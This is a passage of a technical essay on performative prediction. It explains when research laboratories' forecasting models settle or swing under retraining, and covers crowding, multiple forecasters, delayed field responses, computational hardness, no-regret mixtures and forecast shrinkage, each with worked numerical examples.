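| 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 1, 0.40, 0.76, 0.54 | Settles at 0.625 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Swings forever |
| 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 | 1, −0.20, 1.24, −0.49 | Swings more and more widely |

In the top row, retraining settles as the theorem predicts, at a forecast 2.5 times a, the payoff the direction would have had by itself. The laboratory's forecasts are accurate by then, but the forecast itself causes 60% of the payoff they predict. At an sκ of 0.9, the forecast would still settle, at ten times a.

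Perdomo and colleagues show that settling has a benefit, since every stable predictor lies within 2Lε/γ of every performatively optimal one, where L is again the Lipschitz constant of the loss. But the optimal predictor also influences its data, so it may be just as far from a. In the linear example, the stable and optimal forecasts are identical if the noise in the outcomes doesn't depend on the forecast.

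Fields also change for reasons unrelated to any laboratory, so the value of a may change between rounds. Lee and Zrnic prove that the excess error from retraining then depends on how far the stable predictor moves over time. Influence increases the lag. If the value of a rises steadily, a laboratory with no influence stays one round behind, because it always fits last round's data. The forecasts of a laboratory with an sκ of 0.6 end up two and a half rounds behind the stable value, which is more than seven years if each round takes three years.

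### Crowding and bandwagons

A negative κ means that a favourable forecast lowers the payoff, for instance because newcomers crowd into the direction and compete for the same results. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues use traffic as their example. Suppose rain adds 30 minutes to a journey, but each minute of delay in the forecast keeps enough drivers off the road to cut the actual delay by half a minute. If a service forecasts a 30-minute delay, the actual delay is only 15 minutes. If it then forecasts 15, more drivers return and the delay rises to 22.5. As the service keeps updating, its forecasts alternate above and below 20 minutes, getting closer each time until they settle there. If each forecast minute cut the delay by more than a minute, the errors would grow instead.

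When κ is positive, a favourable forecast raises the payoff, and a failure to settle is harder to notice than forecasts that swing back and forth, which would alert any laboratory. If sκ is above 1 and the forecast starts above the stable value, results keep exceeding the forecast. To the laboratory, this looks like repeated good news about a direction it had underrated.

Real payoffs cannot grow forever, so the run ends at a limit. Suppose the forecast is A's lead over B on a scale from −1 to 1, a is 0.1 in A's favour and sκ is 1.5. With a first forecast of 0, A reaches the maximum lead in five rounds. With a first forecast of −0.3, B reaches its maximum lead in six, although A would be ahead if nobody responded to forecasts. Retraining stops in both cases, but whether A or B ends up ahead depends on the first forecast.

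### Evidence on attention and payoff

Citation data mostly suggest a positive κ. *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications* (2021) found that papers in fast-growing topics have a citation advantage over papers in slow-growing or declining ones in all eight disciplines it covered. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found a similar pattern in AI, where conference authors had more impact in years when their topics' share of the conferences was growing. Both results are associations, and a topic's quality may attract both researchers and citations.

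In *Academic Bubbles*, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) use 857,025 papers on human genes to try to separate crowding from importance. They estimate a gene's importance from the number of diseases that large genetic surveys link to it, since those surveys scan all genes whether or not anyone has studied them. At the same level of importance, papers on less-studied genes receive 0.2 fewer citations a year, about 7% of the average of 2.85.

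They also compare genes that have a close counterpart in mice with genes that don't. Genes with a counterpart attract more research, and this comparison again suggests that papers on crowded genes receive more citations. Its estimates of roughly 7 and 11 citations are hard to believe, because they are two to four times what an average paper receives in a year, so the comparison supports the sign of the effect more than its size. Mouse experiments may also improve the papers, which would earn them citations without any crowding.

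The evidence for a negative κ comes from research on competition. In an MIT economics thesis, Stein (2021) studied races between teams trying to publish the same protein structure. Losing teams were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and they received 20% fewer citations. This penalty applies only to teams that lose a race. If a crowd raised a team's chance of losing from 5% to 25%, the expected loss would be 4% of its citations, which the 7% advantage of a well-studied subject could outweigh.

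The sign also differs between fields and measures of payoff. *Research Explosion* (2023) estimates how the number of papers already published affects the citations a new paper can expect, and finds the most positive effect in chemistry and the most negative in business. Lowery and colleagues find that papers on crowded genes get more citations from clinical research but fewer from company patents. κ could therefore be negative for a laboratory that trains its predictor on patents but positive for a laboratory in the same field that trains its predictor on academic citations.

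The sign can also change over time. Evans and co-authors traced 28,504 biomedical subfields and found that subfields whose ideas had spread little beyond a narrow social and scientific circle were prone to abrupt falls in popularity. Cardiac stem cell research collapsed in this way, while cancer immunotherapy kept growing. A predictor trained during the rise would learn that attention benefits a subfield, and its training data would contain no warning of the fall.

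For predictors that learn from citations, κ seems more likely to be positive than negative. The same probably holds for benchmark scores, since having more people tune a method can raise its best score but rarely lowers it. But all these studies measure how payoff changes with the size of the crowd, and κ also depends on whether a forecast attracts a crowd. If researchers avoid topics that have been forecast, as Khosrowi thinks some will, and crowds raise citations, κ is negative. No study seems to have estimated κ, so nobody can yet calculate a critical share for a real field.

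### From performative power to sensitivity

Performative power enters the theorem through the distance between datasets. Here the data point z(u) has to be whatever the predictor learns from, such as the results of a researcher's projects, and not only the topic profile. If the predictor also learns from the laboratory's own projects, the population has to include them.

Hardt and colleagues supply the connecting step in an appendix. To turn the current data into the data that would exist under another predictor θ, pair each researcher with themselves and move that person's data from the current value to the new one. By the definition of P, the average distance moved is at most P. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to make the change, so

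W(D(θ_now), D(θ)) ≤ P.

The Wasserstein distance may be much smaller than P. In the earlier example, where ten researchers moved from topic A to topic B and ten moved from B to A, P was at least 0.2, but the Wasserstein distance between the topic distributions is zero, so a predictor trained only on the field's mix of topics would have nothing new to learn.

Sensitivity divides the shift in the data by the change in the predictor that caused it. That ratio is the product of two others:

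(shift in data ÷ change in predictor) = (change in the laboratory's choices ÷ change in predictor) × (shift in data ÷ change in the laboratory's choices).

P measures only the effect of the laboratory's choices. Whether retraining settles depends as much on how readily the laboratory acts on its forecasts, as three invented laboratories show. Each uses squared error, so ρ equals ε.

| Laboratory | P | How it acts on a forecast | Sensitivity |
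|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.2 | Moves its budget gradually as the forecast goes from 0 to 1 | 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2 |
| Decisive | 0.2 | Moves its whole budget as the forecast goes from 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.2 ÷ 0.02 = 10 |
| Powerful but cautious | 0.8 | Moves its budget gradually as the forecast goes from 0 to 1 | 0.8 ÷ 1 = 0.8 |

Retraining is guaranteed to settle for the powerful laboratory but not for the decisive one, which has only a quarter as much power. A laboratory that never looked at its own forecasts would have a sensitivity of zero however much power it had. No single value of P can therefore serve as the threshold.

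Field studies can show that a laboratory violates the condition, but not that it meets it. Suppose a laboratory raises its forecast for a direction by 0.1, and a good study finds that this raised the average payoff by 0.12. The average can't change by more than the Wasserstein distance, so ε is at least 1.2 and the guarantee no longer applies. If the payoff rose by only 0.03, the ratio for that change is at least 0.3. This doesn't show that the condition holds, because some other change of forecast might have a far larger effect. Even a clear violation would show only that retraining may not settle.

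Existing studies don't estimate that ratio. The rough figure of 0.05 for AlphaFold's effect on protein research is only the shift in data, and the change in forecast to divide it by is unknown. To calculate the ratio, an investigator would need the laboratory's dated internal forecasts and a causal estimate of how the field responded.

### How a little power can be enough

A decisive laboratory is plausible, because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Farina and Perdomo call the assumption that predictions have only weak and smoothly varying effects "patently false in practice". They give the example of doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold. Outcomes jump when a prediction crosses that threshold, so no finite ε exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) treats such jumps as common. Funders who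 use a cut-off score also create them, as does a laboratory that puts all its staff on whichever direction has the best forecast.

Suppose 90% of the outcomes in a direction average 0.5 whatever the laboratory forecasts. The other 10% come from groups that do well only if newcomers stay away. Newcomers arrive when the forecast is above 0.5, so these outcomes are 1 when the forecast is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

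A forecast of 0.45 keeps newcomers out, and the average outcome is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.55, so the laboratory raises its forecast to 0.55. Newcomers then arrive, the average falls to 0.45, and the laboratory lowers its forecast back to 0.45. The cycle repeats forever. No stable forecast exists, because even a forecast of exactly 0.5 produces an average of 0.55. Perdomo and colleagues give a version in which every outcome flips, so the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1.

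P is only 0.1 here, since one outcome in ten changes by 1. A laboratory with very little power can therefore keep its own forecasts from settling, and reducing P would not help unless it reached zero. If only 1% of outcomes flipped, the forecasts would still alternate between 0.495 and 0.505.

What a small P does guarantee is a small swing. Steps 2 to 5 of the proof work for any two datasets, even when the response jumps, and they give

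‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (β/γ) × W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ 2βP/γ.

After the first round, all the forecasts lie within 2βP/γ of one another, whether or not they settle. The factor of 2 is there because any two predictors may lead to data up to 2P apart. In the example, β/γ is 1 and one of the two alternating forecasts is always the current one, so the limit is P, which the swing of 0.1 reaches exactly.

A small swing in the forecast can still cause a large shift in the laboratory's staffing. If this direction's forecast alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 while the rival's stays at 0.5, a laboratory that backs the leader would move all its staff every round. P would not include those staff, because it counts only outsiders.

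Spreading out the response solves the problem in this example. Suppose the newcomers' cut-offs are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 instead of all being 0.5. The same tenth of the outcomes can still flip, but now they flip gradually as the forecast crosses that range. Each rise of 0.1 in the forecast lowers the average outcome by 0.025, so ρ is 0.25 and the forecasts settle at 0.5. If the cut-offs spanned a range of width w, ρ would be 0.1/w, which is below 1 as long as the range is wider than 0.1, the share of outcomes that can flip.

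## Several laboratories, delayed responses and retraining beyond the threshold

The critical share worked out above applies when one laboratory retrains and the others keep their forecasts fixed. In practice, several laboratories forecast the same field, and each one's forecasts affect the results that the others learn from.

Suppose three laboratories forecast the payoff of one research direction. The direction would pay 1 if none of them had any influence, but a favourable forecast draws in competitors:

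payoff = 1 − 0.5 × (the sum of the three forecasts).

If all three forecast 0.4, the payoff is 0.4 and none has a reason to change. If one laboratory moved away from 0.4 while the others stayed, it would soon return, because each refit halves its error. But if all three start at 0.5 and refit together, their forecasts go to 0.25, then 0.625, 0.0625 and 0.906, because each round multiplies the error by 1.5 and reverses its direction.

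Each laboratory's influence is half the level at which retraining would stop settling, so testing one laboratory at a time would not reveal the problem. A single laboratory with an influence of 1.5 would produce the same forecasts. Splitting that laboratory into three would give each part less to gain from exaggerating, as in the mixture economy, but would not reduce the swings.

Whether the three laboratories refit in turn or together does matter. If they take turns, and the field responds fully after each refit, the largest error falls from 0.1 to 0.036 after three turns each. If they refit together, it grows to 0.34 after three refits. Taking turns works because each laboratory sees the effect of the others' corrections before making its own. It would not help if favourable forecasts raised the payoff by as much as they lower it here, because each laboratory would then add to the others'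 errors.

### Who moves whom

Narang and co-authors extended the convergence theorem to many forecasters. In Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, one example is a group of mapping services that forecast the same journey times and jointly affect them. Each forecaster i has its own version of ρ, which uses the most its data can shift per unit change in everybody's predictors taken together. Retraining settles if

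√(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₙ²) < 1.

In the example with three laboratories, each ρᵢ is 0.87 and the root is 1.5. If n laboratories have equal influence on a shared outcome, the condition requires their influences to add up to less than 1, so with ten laboratories each would have to stay below 0.1.

The root can be too pessimistic because it does not account for which laboratories influence which. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, replace it with a table whose entry in row i and column j is the most that a unit change in laboratory j's predictor can move laboratory i's next predictor. The table's *spectral radius* is the long-run factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each round as it passes between laboratories. If it is below 1, retraining settles.

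The next table compares the two conditions in four arrangements, with squared error throughout.

| Arrangement | Root of summed squares | Spectral radius | Outcome of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, each lowering a shared payoff by 0.5 per unit forecast | 1.5 | 1.5 | Swings grow |
| Three laboratories, lowering it by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.8 | Settles |
| Four laboratories in a ring, each moving only the next one, by 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Settles |
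| Two laboratories, one raising a shared payoff by 0.9 and the other lowering it by 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Settles in two rounds |

The ring follows an example by Mahrous and Di Pietro. In it, a disturbance shrinks by a fifth each time a laboratory passes it on, regardless of the number of laboratories, but the root grows with that number. The last row shows that retraining can settle even when both conditions fail. Neither condition accounts for the direction of an influence, so both miss cases where two laboratories' influences cancel out.

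Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases with a spectral radius above 1 where no learning rule helps. In these cases, the excess loss of any forecaster that sees only its own data grows in proportion to time, and this growth lasts longer the closer the radius is to 1. These are worst cases, and a particular field may be easier.

Using any of these conditions requires an estimate of how strongly the data respond. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, measure this during retraining by recording how much the slope of each forecaster's loss changes when everyone's predictors change. They then adjust the losses until the condition holds. This is practical for firms that reset prices every week, but a laboratory with one round every three years would have few changes to measure, and some of those changes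 would have other causes.

### Chaos in a shared forecast

Forecasters can also respond to new data by adjusting their predictors a little instead of refitting them completely. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied this with several forecasters of one outcome. In their example, hedge funds predict a price and trade on their predictions, and the trades move the price. A fund's influence λᵢ could be its available capital. The total, L = λ₁ + … + λₙ, is the *collective influence*.

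Each forecaster divides a fixed weight among several indicators. After every round it shifts weight towards the indicators that would have reduced its error, by an amount that depends on its learning rate, η. Piliouras and Yu prove that, for given influences and under some technical conditions, the forecasts converge if the learning rates are small enough. But if the learning rate is fixed, the system is chaotic when collective influence exceeds a certain level. They call this level a *carrying capacity*, the ecological term for the largest population that a habitat can support.

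The proof covers two indicators and a common learning rate. It uses the definition of chaos given by the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. An uncountable set of starting points exists such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close but always separate later. The system also has cycles of every length. It is deterministic, but a tiny error in measuring its present state can ruin a long-range prediction.

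In Piliouras and Yu's simulations, the stable predictor puts a weight of 0.7 on the first indicator. With a collective influence of L = 14 and a learning rate of η = 0.05, the weight moves chaotically, and so does the forecasters' error. With a small enough learning rate, the weight settles at 0.7, even when the forecasters estimate the slope from a limited sample. Their equations imply that a small disturbance dies away only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.476. A learning rate of 0.05 therefore allows a collective influence of about 8.5, and halving the rate allows about 18. Forecasters who refitted completely each round would fail to settle once L passed 1, so updating in small steps keeps the weight stable under much greater collective influence.

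Piliouras and Yu conclude that chaos follows when enough forecasters join, however cautious they are. Their conclusion requires each newcomer to add influence. If ten laboratories compete for the attention of the same 100 researchers, an eleventh may only take some of that attention from the others, leaving L unchanged. The model also covers only outcomes that fall when forecasts rise, as when a research direction suffers from crowding.

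### Many small laboratories with one predictor

If each of 100 small groups lowers a direction's payoff by 0.015 per unit of its forecast, their combined influence is 1.5, the same as that of the three laboratories. If they all refit together, the swings grow just as fast, even though no funder would call any one of the groups dominant.

Groups that make their own forecasts are unlikely to refit at the same time, because they have different grant cycles and read different papers. If they refit one after another, the swings caused by crowding die out. A shared predictor removes this protection, because all 100 groups may change their forecasts in the same month when its developer issues a new version.

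An investigator should therefore treat the users of one predictor as a single actor and ask how far the field would move if the predictor changed for all of them. The developer could reduce the swings by releasing new versions to a few groups at a time. This would work only if the field responded between releases, and it would not be enough if favourable forecasts raised payoffs.

### A field that takes years to respond

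The distribution map assumes that the data depend only on the predictor now in use. In a *stateful* model they also depend on earlier ones. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes the first such model, by Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj:

Dₜ = (1 − r) Dₜ₋₁ + r D(θₜ).

Dₜ is the distribution of data in round t, and r is the fraction of the remaining gap that the population closes in each round. If r is 1, everyone responds at once, as in the ordinary model. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a music service whose listeners' tastes depend on years of recommendations.

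Suppose a field closes a fifth of the gap each year, so r is 0.2. Each entry below is the factor by which one refit multiplies a forecast's distance from the balance point, which is the forecast that would come true once the field had fully responded. A negative factor means the forecast overshoots the balance point.

| Time between refits | Crowding: full response −1.5 | Self-fulfilling: full response +1.5 |
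|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 3 years | −0.22 | 1.24 |
| 7 years | −0.98 | 1.40 |
| 10 years | −1.23 | 1.45 |

Under crowding, a laboratory's forecasts settle easily if it retrains faster than the field responds. It corrects each forecast when only part of the reaction has arrived, so it never sees the full overshoot. A laboratory that waits ten years for the field to finish responding sees a more complete reaction, but its forecasts swing more widely with each retraining.

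When forecasts raise payoffs, frequent retraining moves the forecast away from the balance point faster. Each annual refit increases that distance by only 10%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary progress, but over ten years the distance grows 2.6-fold, compared with 1.45-fold if there is only one refit in that time.

Fast retraining also hides how much influence a laboratory has. If the full response is −1.5 and the laboratory raises its forecast by 0.1, the payoff eventually falls by 0.15, but by only 0.03 in the first year. An analyst who divided 0.03 by 0.1 would report an influence of 0.3 and conclude that retraining was safe at any interval.

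These results depend on a gradual response. Suppose instead that grants and unfinished theses keep everyone from reacting for three years, and then everyone reacts fully. Annual retraining would then not damp forecast errors. An error in this year's forecast would return a few years later, one and a half times as large and with the opposite sign. Real fields probably combine gradual and delayed responses, but no study seems to have measured the proportions in any field.

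### Why one stable predictor can be hard to find

Retraining may fail above ρ = 1, but another method might still find a stable predictor. One always exists if the sensitivity is finite, the loss is strongly convex and the parameters are restricted to a closed, bounded range. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-complete, even when ρ is only just above 1.

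PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. A typical problem gives a rule for following a path through an enormous network. One end of the path is known, so there must be another, and the task is to find it. Following the path could take more steps than any computer can manage, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A problem is complete for PPAD if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. Computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is another complete problem. Most computer scientists doubt that any complete problem has a fast general solution.

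Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness even for squared error and a response that is linear in the predictor's parameters. How far ρ must exceed 1 before their result applies depends on the precision required. A predictor is good enough for most purposes if refitting could not lower the loss noticeably, so one can ask for a gap of at most 0.001 on their measure. At that precision, the result already applies at a ρ of about 1.07. If ρ exceeds 1 by a much smaller amount, a fast method exists.

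They also prove a result that does not depend on any assumption about fast algorithms. Even if a forecaster can choose any predictor and learn exactly what retraining would produce from it, the number of trials needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For a laboratory, each trial means adopting a forecast and waiting years for the field to respond.

Both results concern the hardest possible cases with many parameters. When a predictor is a single number, as in most of the examples here, finding a stable value takes one division. Still, the results establish that replacing retraining with a better procedure would not always avoid the trouble above ρ = 1.

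### Stability by mixing predictors

Some problems have no stable predictor, as in the earlier example where a laboratory's forecasts alternate between 0.45 and 0.55. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the forecaster choose at random among several predictors. They call this a *stable mixture* if no single predictor would have done better on the data the mixture produced.

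Their method relies on *regret*. After T rounds, a forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor, chosen in hindsight and scored on the same data:

Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

A learning method has *no regret* if its average regret per round shrinks to zero (or below) whatever data arrive, even when an opponent sees each predictor before choosing the data.

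Farina and Perdomo prove that any such method yields a nearly stable mixture, whatever the population's response:

1. Keep all the predictors θ₁, …, θ_T that the method put into use, and pick one of them at random with equal chances.
2. The mixture's expected loss is then the average, over the T rounds, of each predictor's expected loss on the data it brought about.
3. A rival predictor θ′ has to face the same mixture of data, so its loss is also an average over those rounds.
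4. The difference between the two averages is at most the regret divided by T, apart from luck in which data points turned up. That luck averages out to zero, because each point is a fair draw from the distribution its predictor caused.
5. The method has no regret even against a hostile opponent, so it has none against a population that merely reacts. Dividing by T makes the difference vanish as the rounds accumulate.

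The argument does not use sensitivity, so ρ may be large or infinite. The same proof covers any number of forecasters. If each of the three laboratories uses a no-regret method on its own data, their joint history is a stable mixture.

Farina and Perdomo show one limit of the theorem with a bounded, non-convex loss for which every mixture leaves a gap of at least a quarter. The theorem also assumes that people respond to the predictor actually drawn. A school that assesses each pupil with a randomly chosen model meets this assumption, since each pupil reacts to one prediction, but a laboratory that drew a model for each funding decision might not, because outsiders could be watching its overall budget.

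Time is a harder limit for science. For squared error with forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, the proven bound on the gap after T rounds of retraining on all past data is (1 + ln T)/T. After ten rounds this is 0.33. Always predicting 0.5 would never give an error above 0.25, so if a laboratory retrains every three years, the bound gives no useful guarantee for the first 30 years. The actual gap may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

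Farina and Perdomo later found a method that needs far fewer rounds when high precision is required. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and each tenfold gain in precision adds about the same number of rounds. They also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. If ρ is at most 1, the average of the predictors in their mixture is a stable predictor, which connects the new idea of stability with the old one. But their method chooses each predictor for what it will reveal, so a laboratory using it would have to spend years on an agenda it did not believe in.

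### The latest data or the whole record

Retraining as defined so far uses only the data from the last round and is not a no-regret method. In the alternating example, the laboratory always forecasts what happened last time and misses by 0.1, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have missed by 0.05, so the laboratory's regret grows by the same amount every round.

The no-regret version fits the predictor to every round so far. By round t, the newest data make up about 1/t of the record, so the forecast moves less and less. This makes a large difference for the three laboratories at the start of this section.

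| Training data | Successive forecasts by all three |
|---|---|
| Latest round | 0.500, 0.250, 0.625, 0.063, 0.906 |
| Whole record | 0.500, 0.250, 0.438, 0.406, 0.402 |

The errors shrink toward zero however strong the crowding is, though the early swings can be large. But the forecasts adjust slowly to new conditions. If, after 20 rounds, cheaper computers suddenly doubled a direction's payoff, the next forecast would reflect only about a twentieth of the change.

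The field can keep fluctuating even after the forecast has nearly settled. In the alternating example, training on the whole record gives forecasts of 0.45, 0.55, 0.50, 0.517, 0.50 and 0.51, which approach 0.5. But newcomers arrive only when the forecast is above 0.5, so even these small changes make them alternate between arriving and staying away, and the payoff switches between 0.45 and 0.55 as often as before.

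### A self-fulfilling run

Averaging works against crowding because successive errors point in opposite directions and cancel. When a forecast helps to bring itself about, the errors all point the same way. Suppose

new forecast = −0.1 + 1.5 × old forecast,

with payoffs and forecasts kept between 0 and 1. Left to itself, the direction would fail. A high forecast attracts enough people and money to make it succeed.

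A laboratory that starts at 0.25 forecasts 0.275, 0.313, 0.369 and so on, and reaches 1 after seven refits. One that starts at 0.15 falls to 0 after four. Both ends are performatively stable, because a forecast of 1 brings a payoff of 1 and a forecast of 0 brings a payoff of 0. A forecast of 0.2 is also performatively stable, but the slightest disturbance sends the laboratory towards 0 or 1.

Training on the whole record slows the forecast's rise but does not stop it. When the forecast starts at 0.25, the payoff first reaches 1 in the 90th round instead of the seventh, and the forecast keeps rising towards 1 after that. Ninety rounds would take 270 years at three years a round, but only about three months for a recommendation system that retrains every day.

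At either end, the laboratory's forecasts are perfect and its regret stops growing. The laboratory at 0 has a record of failure that fully supports its pessimism, and that record does not show that the direction would have had a payoff of 1 with more support. Regret does not measure this loss, because it scores every rival forecast on the outcomes that occurred, not on those the rival would have caused. The stateful version of Farina and Perdomo's theorem has the same limitation. It holds even if each forecast permanently changes the field, so a laboratory could have no regret about a line of research that its own forecasts had closed down. Farina and Perdomo also cite earlier work showing that a stable predictor can be the worst one available once its effect on the data is included.

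### Shrinking the forecast

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a remedy for strong self-fulfilling effects. It assumes that each payoff is the sum of a *stable signal*, which no forecast can change, and a part proportional to the forecast. In the example, the stable signal is −0.1 and the feedback, the constant of proportionality, is 1.5. Hardt adds a penalty δ for large forecasts to the squared error, which divides the result of every refit by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges whenever the absolute value of the feedback is less than 1 + δ.

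With δ = 1, the example becomes −0.05 + 0.75 × the old forecast. A forecast that starts at 0.25 now moves to 0.138, 0.053 and then 0. Even a laboratory that starts at 1 ends at 0, which is the right answer for a direction with no value of its own. Hardt's theorem does not cover the limits at 0 and 1, but the calculation still works here.

The shrunken forecasts are deliberately inaccurate. A direction with a stable signal of 0.1 and the same feedback would settle at a forecast of 0.2 while its payoff was 0.4. This does no harm if the laboratory only wants to rank directions and all of them respond equally. If they respond differently, the ranking can be wrong. A second direction with a better signal of 0.15 but a feedback of 0.5 would settle at a forecast of 0.1 and rank below the first. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that a heavy penalty may remove the stable predictors that were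 worth finding.

Hardt shows that the feedback can be calculated from three successive forecasts. In the unpenalised example, the forecasts are 0.25, 0.275 and 0.3125. The second change, 0.0375, is 1.5 times the first, 0.025, so the feedback is 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 × 0.25 from 0.275 leaves the stable signal, −0.1. After two refits, the laboratory could learn that its own influence was producing the favourable forecasts.

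This works only if the stable signal and the feedback stay the same in the meantime, as Hardt acknowledges. Suppose forecasts had no effect, and cheaper computers raised the payoff to 0.275 in the first round and 0.3125 in the second. The laboratory would make the same three forecasts, and the calculation would again give a feedback of 1.5.
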